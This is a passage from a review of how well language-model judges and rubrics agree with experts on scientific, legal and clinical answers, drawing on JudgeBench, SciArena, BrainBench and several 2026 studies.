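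In a medical comparison by Liu and colleagues, giving the judge a checklist seems to have lowered the trained model's score. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by rewarding the answers that a judge preferred, then scored it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with checklists written by physicians. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the pairwise judge, the model scored 0.172 when the judge was given a checklist during training and 0.246 when it was not.

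Both scores are below the model's score of 0.266 before training, so neither version of the judge improved it. The model scored 0.310 when it was trained with the same judge rating single answers against the checklist. Pairwise training also improved the score with two other judges, GPT-4o-mini (0.312) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (0.306), but the paper is inconsistent about whether those two saw a checklist. The evidence against checklists therefore comes from one judge, with one reported score per condition. These scores also measure how well a model performed after training on the verdicts, which is only indirectly related to how often the judge agreed with physicians.

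### Five ways to apply a rubric in biology

The most direct evidence from science comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of using a rubric to score single answers:

- Single rubric: the judge receives the whole rubric and gives a score in one call.
- List of items: the judge marks each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the marks.
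- Rewritten rubric: a model first expands the rubric with more detailed rules and examples.
- Decomposed criteria: a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program fits their weights.
- Tuned prompt: a program searches for the wording that works best on artificial examples.

One of their two biology data sets, BioTAQ, has 48 long answers about laboratory techniques. Three biologists with doctorates scored each answer against a list of 1 to 22 items. The table shows how far each judge's score was from the biologists' average, as a share of the scale, so lower values are better. The researchers did not try decomposed criteria on biology.

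| Judge | Single rubric | List of items | Rewritten rubric | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 14.9% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 19.2% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 18.4% | 20.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 25.8% | 25.1% |

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default. That advice holds on these answers for the two strongest judges, but the three weaker ones did better with one item at a time. With only 48 answers, most of these differences are within the margin of error, although the improvement for Claude 3.5 Haiku is large. A weak model may lose track of a long list that a stronger one can handle in a single call.

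The second data set favours the single rubric more clearly. It contains 70 attempts by AI agents to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software. Biologists scored each attempt from 0 to 6, and all five judges gave scores closer to the biologists' with the single rubric than with the list of items. Decomposed criteria also did worse than the single rubric with every judge on the two non-scientific data sets, which contain student essays and responses to harmful requests.

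Three research assistants with at most introductory college biology also scored the BioTAQ answers, and their scores were off by an average of 18.7% of the scale. GPT-4.1 did better, but the difference was not significant after the researchers allowed for variation between individual graders.

All the judges in this study are now old, and one weak model wrote all 48 BioTAQ answers. The error measure is also weak evidence of how well a judge chooses between two answers. A judge that is off by 12% of the scale can easily tell a good answer from a poor one but may put two similar answers in the wrong order.

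### Rubric totals against direct comparison

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding up an answer's scores on a checklist picks the same winner as asking experts directly, as it should if experts can write down what makes an answer good. The study used 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers to each task and was told to make them excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as depth, precision and completeness. For each task, a lawyer either compared the answers in pairs, with no ties allowed, or scored each one against a checklist written by other legal experts.

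| | Direct comparison | Checklist scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that favoured the intended better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The two rows on quality give very different impressions because the rank correlation pools the judgements of many lawyers. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 votes per task. If each vote is right 67% of the time and the votes are independent, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helps the checklist scores much less, because a fault in the checklist affects every lawyer who uses it. The correlation also covers only three levels, so swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5. For a single verdict on a single pair, the relevant gap is between 67% and 54%.

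The intended order also had a serious weakness as a standard because the answer meant to be better was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order more often than any lawyer did. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker answers to make them longer than the excellent ones and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

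Suppose length adds L percentage points to the excellent answer's win rate when that answer is longer and subtracts L when it is shorter, while all other differences add Q. Then 50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7, which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. On these assumptions, about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the excellent answers, when those were longer, was associated with length. This is not necessarily a bias, because a longer legal analysis may cover more of the issues, and the regenerated answers may have improved in substance as they got longer.

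Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience chose the intended answer in 56% of comparisons, compared with 75% for those with three years or fewer. The groups are small, but the difference suggests that the intended order may not reflect expert judgment.

All eight language models in the study also recovered the intended order more often by comparing answers than by scoring them with checklists. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered it 89% of the time with comparisons and 47% with checklists, while the figures for GPT-5.4 were 60% and 43%. Opus 4.8 did far better than the lawyers, but this may partly reflect a preference for longer answers, because length almost perfectly predicted the intended order.

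*PRBench* seems to support the opposite view, because the better model judges agreed with an expert on single checklist items about as well as another expert did. Two experts and several model judges marked every checklist item for answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks. Cohen's kappa between the two experts was 0.589. Agreement with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

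Both results can hold because they concern different steps. Akyürek and colleagues tested whether a judge can tell if an answer contains a given point, while *JudgmentBench* tested whether adding up such points ranks answers correctly. A judge can identify the points accurately even when their total ranks the answers wrongly.

A judge's small errors on checklist items add up, and items on which two answers are equal add only noise to the comparison. Suppose a checklist has 16 equally weighted items. Answers A and B are equal on 14 of them, and only A satisfies the other two. If the judge marks each item correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, A gets the higher total in only 75% of cases. The totals tie in 15%, and B wins in the remaining 10%.

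Most rubric items may also fail to separate the answers. In *JudgmentBench*, about three quarters of item-by-item comparisons between quality levels were ties. In the rest, the higher-quality answer gained the point only slightly more often. Between excellent and good answers, the excellent one gained it in 13% of all comparisons and the good one in 11%. A judge that compares two answers directly can look at their differences, including any that the rubric leaves out.

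Neither study includes science, but errors on individual items can accumulate in any checklist. How useful the items are probably depends on the type of question. For a derivation or a calculation, an expert can write down the right result and the necessary steps for a judge to check. Persuasiveness and strategic judgment, which lawyers may recognise without being able to list, matter less for these questions. A research proposal or an assessment of conflicting evidence is more like the legal tasks, so a checklist is more likely to leave out what experts value.

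Adding up rubric points also works badly for some scientific questions, because points for background and citations should not make up for a failed inference. For example, a rubric can instead rank any answer with a valid derivation above any answer without one, and use the other points only when both answers have a valid derivation or both lack one.

A pairwise verdict usually tracks overall preference better than marks on individual rubric items, but the marks show where an answer failed. An expert who disagrees with the result can use the marks to check whether the judge misread the answer or the items were weighted wrongly.

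### How rubrics fail

A rubric score reflects only the strengths and faults that the rubric lists. The satellite rubric has no penalty for irrelevant material, so an answer could include pages of it without losing points. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their small model with four judges that scored answers against checklists. The model's average answer grew from about 1,600 characters to between 3,000 and 4,700. When they added a length penalty to the training with GPT-4o-mini, answers fell back to about 1,800 characters and the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314, so the extra text had done little to improve the answers. The judges' bias toward long answers may have caused the growth as much as the checklists did.

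Double counting is harder to spot. Suppose someone adds an item with a weight of 3 to the satellite rubric, for giving the new speed as 7.73 km/s. The second answer contains only one mistake but now loses points for both the new speed and the gain. Under the second set of weights, the first answer would win 7 to 6 instead of losing 4 to 6. The rules for *PRBench* forbid repeated items for this reason. Overlap is hard to avoid entirely in science, because one wrong assumption can spoil several later results.

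Penalties can have a related effect. In *JudgmentBench*, GPT-5.4 gave the excellent answers more positive points than the intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also deducted more for faults (3.0 against 1.9), so their totals were slightly lower. Without the deductions, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 ranked excellent above intermediate rose from 37% to 83%. A longer answer offers more places to find a fault, so deducting points for each one can lower the scores of thorough answers. The lawyers' rankings hardly changed when the researchers removed their deductions.

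A judge cannot check some criteria with the material it has. Li and colleagues built 502 tests of whether a web page could perform a given task. GPT-4.1, which only read the code, approved 90% of the tasks that worked, but 28% of its approvals were wrong. An agent that operated the page was wrong in 18% of its approvals, but it approved only 70% of the working tasks, often because it got stuck. A judge of scientific reasoning has the same problem as GPT-4.1 when a criterion requires the cited study to support the claim and the judge has only the citation. It may then reward an answer for looking well supported. The *TRACE* experiments found that telling the judge to ignore citations altogether can produce ties where a real difference exists.

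Judges can also apply a clear criterion too literally or too loosely. One checklist in *WebDevJudge* required a row for rating a "Demonstration", and the judges rejected a page that labelled the same row "Presentation". In an example from Liu and colleagues, the checklist for a physiology question required the answer to identify the hormone motilin and mention the migrating motor complex, the pattern of gut contractions that motilin regulates. An answer that named only the hormone received 4.00 out of 5 from GPT-4o-mini and 2.63 from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

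When the two judges disagreed strongly about an answer, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher score more than 99% of the time, so the difference in strictness was systematic. General leniency largely cancels out when the same judge scores both answers in a pair, but a judge that overlooks missing steps will fail to distinguish a complete explanation from an incomplete one.

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tried to make judges apply criteria more consistently. They had a model turn each rubric into a checklist once, then used the same checklist for every text. The judge had to mark each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and point to evidence in the text. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples then converted the marks into a final score. On student essays, GPT-4o's weighted kappa with human scores rose from 0.44 with the ordinary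 rubric to 0.71 with this method.

The ordinary rubric was not adjusted with those 200 examples, so the headline comparison overstates what the fixed checklist contributed. Hong and colleagues gave the other methods the same adjustment in further tests and report that it did not account for the gain. However, a simpler checklist method scored higher when Llama-3.1-8B judged summaries. None of their four data sets involved scientific answers.

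### Order effects inside a rubric

Pointwise scoring avoids position bias between answers, but the order in which a rubric lists its scores could still bias the judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* treats a list of scores with descriptions as a multiple-choice question. It tested six open models on the same five score descriptions in ten different orders, with every score appearing in every position equally often. A judge unaffected by order would have chosen each position 20% of the time.

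On a set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 28% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions about equally often. Changing the order of the options changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes need not be serious errors, since several answers to a prompt may have had nearly equal scores, but anyone using the scores to select an answer would have picked a different one.

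Averaging over several orders improved agreement with human scores mainly for the judges with a strong bias. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave roughly two thirds of the improvement that ten orders gave.

The researchers also rotated the order of the criteria in prompts that scored several at once, and the scores shifted again. This matters for pairwise judges that rate both answers on a list of criteria before choosing, as those in *WebDevJudge* did. Swapping the answers doesn't change the order of the criteria, so it can't remove this effect. A researcher would have to shuffle the criteria as well.

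### Who writes the rubric

Experts wrote the checklists for *PRBench*, *JudgmentBench* and BioTAQ. This takes a lot of time, and the lists still need checking. Other experts who reviewed the *PRBench* items accepted 93.9% of them. For *WebDevJudge*, Li and colleagues estimated that writing one checklist by hand took 20 minutes plus background research, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write most of them.

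The researchers first compared human-written checklists with the model's on 50 pairs of web applications. Annotators reached the same verdict on 92% of pairs with the human-written checklists and on 90% with the model's. Without a checklist, annotators had agreed on only 65% of a separate sample of 100 pairs. Most of that improvement came from ties, because agreement without a checklist was already 91% when the researchers excluded them. The model's checklists were sometimes better than the human ones for familiar kinds of application, but they could be too broad or too specific for vague requests.

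High agreement between annotators shows that a checklist is clear, but its criteria can still be wrong. That risk is greater in science, where the model that writes the checklist may fail to identify the difficult step in an argument. If that model makes the same mistake as the judge, the checklist will confirm the judge's error.

The biology results from Dev and colleagues are the only evidence here from a scientific field. On the BioTAQ answers, four of the five judges were slightly less accurate with the model-rewritten rubric than with the biologists' original, but none of the differences was clear. On the DNA-ordering task, the rewritten rubric barely changed the error for two judges but roughly doubled or tripled it for the other three. GPT-4.1's error rose from 3.8% of the scale to 13.3%.

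In these tests the model added detail to an expert rubric, so the results show that rewriting can damage good criteria, but not how well a model would write a rubric from scratch. Developers who train models with checklists often have a model write them from a reference answer, and Yang and colleagues point out that this assumes the reference is sound. It usually is for a textbook derivation, but when specialists disagree on a question, a checklist made from one specialist's answer would penalise the others for reaching different conclusions.

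## Tests against a known correct answer or a later outcome

Expert votes and checklists record specialists' opinions of an answer, which can depend on style as well as substance. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers chose the excellent answers much less often once the weaker ones were longer. If a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether the judge picked the correct response, and if it asks for a prediction, they can wait for the outcome. Both kinds of label are firmer than the "oracle" scores in the best-of-N study, which were themselves ratings.

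Agreement with human votes is a poor guide to whether a judge picks correct answers. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges against human votes on MT-bench and against known answers on JudgeBench. The judges agreed with the human votes on 79% to 85% of pairs on MT-bench, but their accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 65% to 96%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

### How JudgeBench builds and scores its pairs

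*JudgeBench* contains 350 pairs of answers to hard questions that a program can mark: college exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. The researchers had GPT-4o answer each question several times and marked every attempt. They dropped questions where the attempts were all right or all wrong, and for the rest they paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one.

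The same model wrote both answers, so their style is similar. Correct answers average 562 tokens and incorrect ones 561, so choosing the longer answer does not help a judge.

In one pair, the problem is to find how much information a noisy channel can carry when its output has a power of 2, of which 1 is noise. The correct answer subtracts the noise to get a signal power of 1 and a capacity of 0.5 bits. The incorrect one treats the whole output as signal and gets 0.79 bits. Both use the right formula, so the judge has to notice that the incorrect answer puts the wrong signal power into it.

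Little of the test is science. The 154 exam pairs cover 14 disciplines equally, so physics and chemistry have 11 pairs each, the same as law.

The researchers show the judge each pair of answers in both orders. The judge gets credit if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong. The score for random guessing under this rule depends on how the judge guesses, though the paper gives it as 50%.

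| How the judge guesses | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Flips a coin once per pair and keeps to that answer in both orders | 50% |
| Picks A, B or a tie at random in each call | 33% |
| Flips a coin between A and B in each call | 25% |
| Always picks the first slot | 0% |

GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that made it write its own answer first. The first result is better than random guessing, although the researchers described it as no better, because the scoring counts a verdict as wrong if it reverses when the answers swap places. If GPT-4o reversed its verdict on 20% of pairs, for example, it was right in both orders on 51% and wrong in both on only 29%. Inconsistency can also push a score far below 50%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, picked slot A in 624 of 700 calls and scored 7.4%.

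### Scores since 2024

Models trained to reason at length scored much higher. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its low reasoning setting and 80.9% at its high one. By 2026 the best scores were around 95%. The most recent of these are from *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026), which compares cheap and expensive judges.

| Judge | JudgeBench score | Source | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
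| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 50.9% | *JudgeBench* | Must be right in both orders |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 80.9% | *JudgeBench* | Must be right in both orders |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | Norman and colleagues | One call, ties left out |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | Norman and colleagues | One call, ties left out |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | Norman and colleagues | One call, ties left out |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | Norman and colleagues | One call, ties left out |
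| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | Subramanian | Average of both orders |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.1% | Subramanian | Average of both orders |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 94.7% | Subramanian | Average of both orders |

The scoring rules differ, so small gaps between the groups mean little. Averaging gives half credit when a verdict changes with the order of the pair, while the original rule counts it as wrong. Under the original rule, Claude Opus 5.5's 94.7% could be anywhere from 89.4% to 94.7%, still well above o3-mini. Accuracy also leaves out ties while kappa includes them, which is probably why Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher accuracy than Claude Opus 4.6 but a lower kappa (0.84 against 0.88).

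These scores may overstate how well current judges would do on new questions. The pairs have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. The pairs also come from questions that were hard for GPT-4o, and much stronger models may find those questions easy. JudgeBench also includes a second set built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, on which that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. None of these studies tested Claude Opus 5.5 on pairs made from its own inconsistent answers, which would be a closer match to research questions at the limit of a model's ability.

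JudgeBench is easier in one respect because the two answers in each pair are equally long, so the wrong one doesn't look more impressive, as the long satellite answer did. Subramanian also used RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers. GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11 percentage points of accuracy when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, and most of the cheap judges lost between 15 and 33.

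### Solving a question and judging answers to it

A judge that can solve a question can compare each answer with its own solution. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the JudgeBench questions and judged 56.6% of the answer pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% on both tasks. Solving and judging accuracy differed more within individual subjects. GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at solving it (75% against 59%), but worse at judging code than at writing it (60% against 74%).

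*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) checked question by question whether models misjudge the same questions they can't solve, which similar averages don't show. Better solvers were better judges overall, but the models still misjudged 14.9% to 35.2% of the questions they had solved correctly. Putting the correct answer in the prompt raised every model's judging accuracy to about 95%.

In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) is on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the matching point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, found this answer without help. As a judge, it then accepted a response that had halved the x-coordinate to get (2, 2) and rejected the correct response.

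Sun and colleagues trained the model to solve each question before judging, with half the reward for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict. Of the questions it solved correctly, the share it misjudged fell from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only the verdict reduced the share to 30.4%, and rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model trained with both rewards still misjudged 32.5% of the questions it solved. It may have solved some of these by guessing, since the questions are multiple-choice.

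A cheaper remedy is to have a strong model solve the question once, then give its answer to a weaker judge. Subramanian tried this with 14 small "decision models", which return a choice and its probability without writing any text. On their own, they scored between 66.6% and 84.6% on JudgeBench. With a short reference answer from GPT-5.6, 11 of them reached 90% to 93%. The method works only for questions with a definite final answer, and a wrong reference could mislead every judge that uses it.

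### Predicting which paper will be cited more

When a question has no known correct answer, researchers can use later events as labels. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers posted up to the end of 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had clearly more citations. This matching matters because older papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields cite more than others.

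The judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks one. In training, it gets a reward of 1 if the paper it picked has more citations and 0 if not. In the tests, an answer counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper whichever one is shown first. The best of the trained judges, based on the open model Qwen3-30B, scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training.

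Gains from training partly reflect greater consistency. The smallest model started at 5.3%, far below the 25% expected from coin flips, and ended at 61.9%, so much of its improvement must come from giving usable verdicts that agree across the two orders.

The Qwen3-30B judge scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period. The researchers trained another version only on computer science to test how well it judged papers in other fields.

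| Field | Before training | Trained on computer science | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 73.4% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Mathematics | 79.9% | 83.3% | 89.7% |
| Physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
| Other fields | 63.9% | 71.2% | 77.4% |

In physics, training on computer science alone brought less than half the improvement that training on all fields did. Transfer between fields depended on the model, though. A judge based on the older Qwen2.5-32B did about as well in every field when trained on computer science alone as when trained on all fields.

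A judge could also do well by recognising famous authors or popular topics. Tong and colleagues therefore tested 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same faculty member, and 245 pairs on closely matched topics. Training still raised both Qwen3 judges' scores by 8 to 12 points. It also helped them predict peer-review scores and online attention, so the judges had learned something broader than citation counts.

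Citations show how much other researchers use or discuss a paper, and a mistaken paper can attract many of them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers gather few at first, which is a particular problem for papers from 2025. The judge also can't check the work from an abstract. In one example, it correctly favoured a paper on an optimisation algorithm, reasoning partly that such algorithms stay useful for longer than methods for producing training data. That is a sensible reason to expect interest in the paper, but it isn't evidence that the algorithm works.

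### Choosing between ideas or results before the outcome is known

An experiment's result is a better test of scientific judgment than the experiment's popularity. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) uses 1,585 pairs of ideas from AI conference papers. The two ideas in each pair share a goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safety rules. They are compared on at least three benchmarks, and the idea that wins on most of them counts as the better one. At least one idea in every pair appeared after the model's training data ended.

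Without special training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% and OpenAI's o3 did little better. The researchers call this random guessing, but they too counted inconsistent verdicts as wrong, so the models may have had some skill. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, a version of GPT-4.1 that could also search for papers reached 77%. Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning did not improve its score over the untrained model's.

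The human comparison used 45 of the harder pairs, all on language models. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each pair and spent an average of nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of pairs, while the trained system was right on 64.4%. The gap was seven pairs, too few to be confident about the size of the system's lead. Combining the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, gave a score of 60%, two pairs behind the system.

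The experts whose votes were pooled agreed little more than chance would predict. Individual votes matched the majority 75% of the time, compared with an expected 69% for five people flipping coins. Many experts also made the same mistake of preferring a mathematically complex idea that turned out to be ineffective.

The system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea won, which matters because published papers usually report that their own new method beats an older one. It also scored 63.6% on 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had carried out. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) now makes larger tests possible by providing 11,488 labelled pairs from 724 public leaderboards.

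*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench. Each of its 200 main items pairs a published neuroscience abstract with a copy in which the result has been changed, for example from a decrease to an increase, and the task is to pick the original.

| | BrainBench | Research ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 171 neuroscientists | 25 language-model researchers |
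| What the human score measures | Average of individual choices | Majority of five |
| Human accuracy | 63.4% | 48.9% |
| Model accuracy | 81.4% | 64.4% |
| Items | 200 | 45 |

The two human baselines measure different things. BrainBench covers all of neuroscience, so many participants judged work outside their specialty. However, accuracy rose only to 66.2% when only the fifth of responses with the highest self-rated expertise were counted. A majority vote should be more accurate than individuals if their errors are independent, so the low score of the five-person panels suggests that those pairs were harder, that the experts tended to make the same mistakes, or both.

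In BrainBench, Luo and colleagues measured how surprising each abstract was to the model and counted the less surprising one as its choice, so this test didn't use a judge prompt either. The result shows that the models had learned useful patterns from the literature, but not that they could compare two abstracts when asked. The edited abstracts might sound slightly unnatural, which could have helped the models, but awkward wording can't explain the whole result because the models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences.

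The models and the experts found different items hard. Item difficulty correlated at 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. An expert could therefore catch some of a model's errors, while a second model would often repeat them.

Predictions are much less accurate when they aren't a choice between two options. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues) asked 15 models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.2, 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Many of the questions required a number or a written prediction. The models were right on 14% to 26%, and experts on about 20%. The experts were much better at judging which questions they could answer. They were right on about 80% of the questions that they considered predictable without running the experiment and 5% of those that they didn't. The models were right only about 20%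 of the time even when they reported high confidence.

### Changing the data behind an answer

An answer key can mislead a judge when the evidence no longer supports it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (October 2026) tested this on 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. They gave AI agents the original data, a version without the relevant evidence, and a version in which the evidence pointed to a different answer.

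The Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the original data and 83% of the time with no data. In just 41% of cases, they answered correctly, reacted when the evidence disappeared and followed it when it reversed. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the data but still gave it as the answer and received full marks from the benchmark.

Two model judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, then scored the agents' work using the question, the original key and a condensed record of each run. After the evidence was reversed, a run that followed the reversed evidence had only a 10% to 12% chance of outscoring one that didn't, where 50% would mean no preference. Because the judges scored runs one at a time, the study is only indirect evidence about pairwise judging.

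The judges largely did what the prompt required, since it gave them the old key and no warning that the data had changed. When Zhang and Li asked them to grade whether the answer followed from the data, the chance rose above 70%. A pairwise judge with an outdated reference answer could make the same mistake. Errors in keys also aren't rare. From the 22 questions they could check with a statistic, the researchers excluded four because the original data didn't support the official answer.

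### Questions without a key and right answers for wrong reasons

Researchers would mostly want a judge for scientific questions with no known correct answer, such as which explanation to test next or which reading of conflicting studies is more convincing. Outcomes can take years, and they exist only for work that someone carries out. If a laboratory rejects an idea on a judge's advice, it may never learn whether the judge was wrong.

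A key also checks only the part of an answer it covers. In the second satellite example, JudgeBench's method would label the first answer correct because its final number is right. A judge that chose this answer would get full credit even if it had accepted the false inference behind the number.

Checking the judge's written reasoning, as Ebadian and colleagues did, can help expose such cases but isn't conclusive. A more direct test would use pairs in which both final answers are right but only one derivation is sound. A program that compares final answers can't label those pairs, so someone who knows the field has to read both derivations.

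## Expert votes on answers to scientific and clinical questions

Scientists and clinicians vote on answers to questions that no program can grade. Each vote records which answer the expert prefers, and that preference depends on coverage, clarity and sources as well as correctness.

### How SciArena collected its votes

Zhao and colleagues had collected 20,832 votes on SciArena by January 2026. The first voters were 102 researchers in natural science, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications, had used AI literature tools and took an hour of training. The platform later opened to the public, with checks for suspicious voting. When Zhao and colleagues closed it in July 2026, they counted only 3,919 votes from 1,693 users. That count probably excludes the original 102 researchers.

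Both models in a comparison work from the same passages, so neither can win by finding better papers. They must write plain text without headings or bullet points, and another model then puts both answers into the same format. The long satellite answer would lose its headings but keep its length and confident tone. Voters learn which models wrote the answers only after choosing A, B, a tie or "both bad". They picked a winner in 89% of votes, and 50.8% of the winners were in slot B, so position had almost no overall effect on the votes.

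Experts agreed with each other 82% of the time on average, ranging from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. Researchers who judged the same comparisons again after at least two weeks repeated their vote 94% of the time. If experts disagreed only because of careless or wavering votes, two experts would agree about as often as one expert agrees with their own earlier vote. The 12-point gap suggests that much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences in what researchers know or want from an answer. Some voters may have remembered their first choice, which would make the 94% a little too high.

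### How well judges predict the votes

To build SciArena-Eval, Zhao and colleagues drew 500 non-tied votes from each of the four disciplines, half won by answer A and half by answer B. A judge that always picks the same position therefore scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

| Judge | Agreement with expert votes |
|---|---|
| o3 | 65.1% |
| o4-mini | 64.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 63.2% |
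| GPT-4.1 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 60.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.5% |
| Guessing | 50.0% |

With 2,000 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. GPT-5 gained only 2.6 points from its higher reasoning setting, whereas o3-mini gained about ten on JudgeBench. More reasoning can help a judge get a calculation right, but it may not help it predict which of two reasonable summaries a researcher would prefer.

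Voters also ranked o3's answers highest, so favoring its own answers could have raised o3's score as a judge. The effect can't be large, because only about 5% of the platform's comparisons included an answer by o3.

Disagreement between experts explains part of the 35-point gap between o3 and a perfect score. If that disagreement limits the highest achievable score to between 82% and 90%, it accounts for 10 to 18 of those points, and the judge's errors account for the other 17 to 25. With a limit of 90%, o3 would pick the preferable answer on about 69% of pairs.

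A second expert matched the first expert's vote on 82% of pairs, while o3 matched it on 65%, so the same conclusion holds without an estimated ceiling.

There appear to be no published SciArena-Eval scores for judges released in 2026. JudgeBench scores have risen sharply since 2024, but agreement with human votes may not have risen with them. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (August 2026) ran four older open models as judges on 12,249 SciArena pairs, showing each pair in both orders, and studied which features of an answer the judges and the experts rewarded.

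### Judging longer research reports

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit laboratory that hosted SciArena, tested a judge on reports that search systems write in reply to computer-science questions. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, used a benchmark called ScholarQA-CS2, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each report separately on four measures:

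- Answer recall: the share of the required points that the report covers.
- Answer relevance: the share of paragraphs that address the question.
- Citation precision: the share of citations that support the claims they accompany.
- Citation recall: the share of claims that their citations fully support.

The report's overall score is the average of the four. The researchers then used these pointwise scores to compare reports in pairs. The report with the higher score won, unless the gap was small enough to count as a tie. They set the threshold for a tie so that the judge tied about as often as people did.

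Five experts recruited through a freelancing site provided the human verdicts. Four had doctorates and one had a master's degree, and four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. For each question, an expert read reports from three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes per question. Each ranking gives three pairwise verdicts, so 200 questions produced 600 pairs. Two experts judged every pair. The three verdicts aren't independent, because if gold beats silver and silver beats bronze, gold must beat bronze.

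Two experts gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of pairs. The judge agreed with an expert on 51.6% of pairs, and on 62.4% of those where the two experts agreed. By this comparison, the judge is almost as good as a second expert, while o3 fell well short of one on SciArena. The main reason for the difference is that these experts agreed so little. With ties included, the formula gives a ceiling of about 71%.

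Hwang and colleagues also report that agreement between experts rises to 82.9% if they give half credit when one expert votes for a tie and the other picks a winner. But half credit for every disagreement would raise agreement from 55.0% to only 77.5%, so the 82.9% must come from a different calculation.

Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. When Hwang and colleagues kept only the two best systems, the experts agreed with each other on 55.3% of pairs and the judge agreed with them on 43.4%. With one strong and one weak system, the figures were 73.1% and 83.7%. This complicates Zhao and colleagues' comparison of SciArena-Eval with general chat test sets, where they note that similar judges exceed 70%. Scientific answers may be harder to judge, but the answers in the chat test sets may also differ more in quality.

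Hwang and colleagues reran the scoring with several other models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and agreement stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%.

### Why rankings can agree when single verdicts do not

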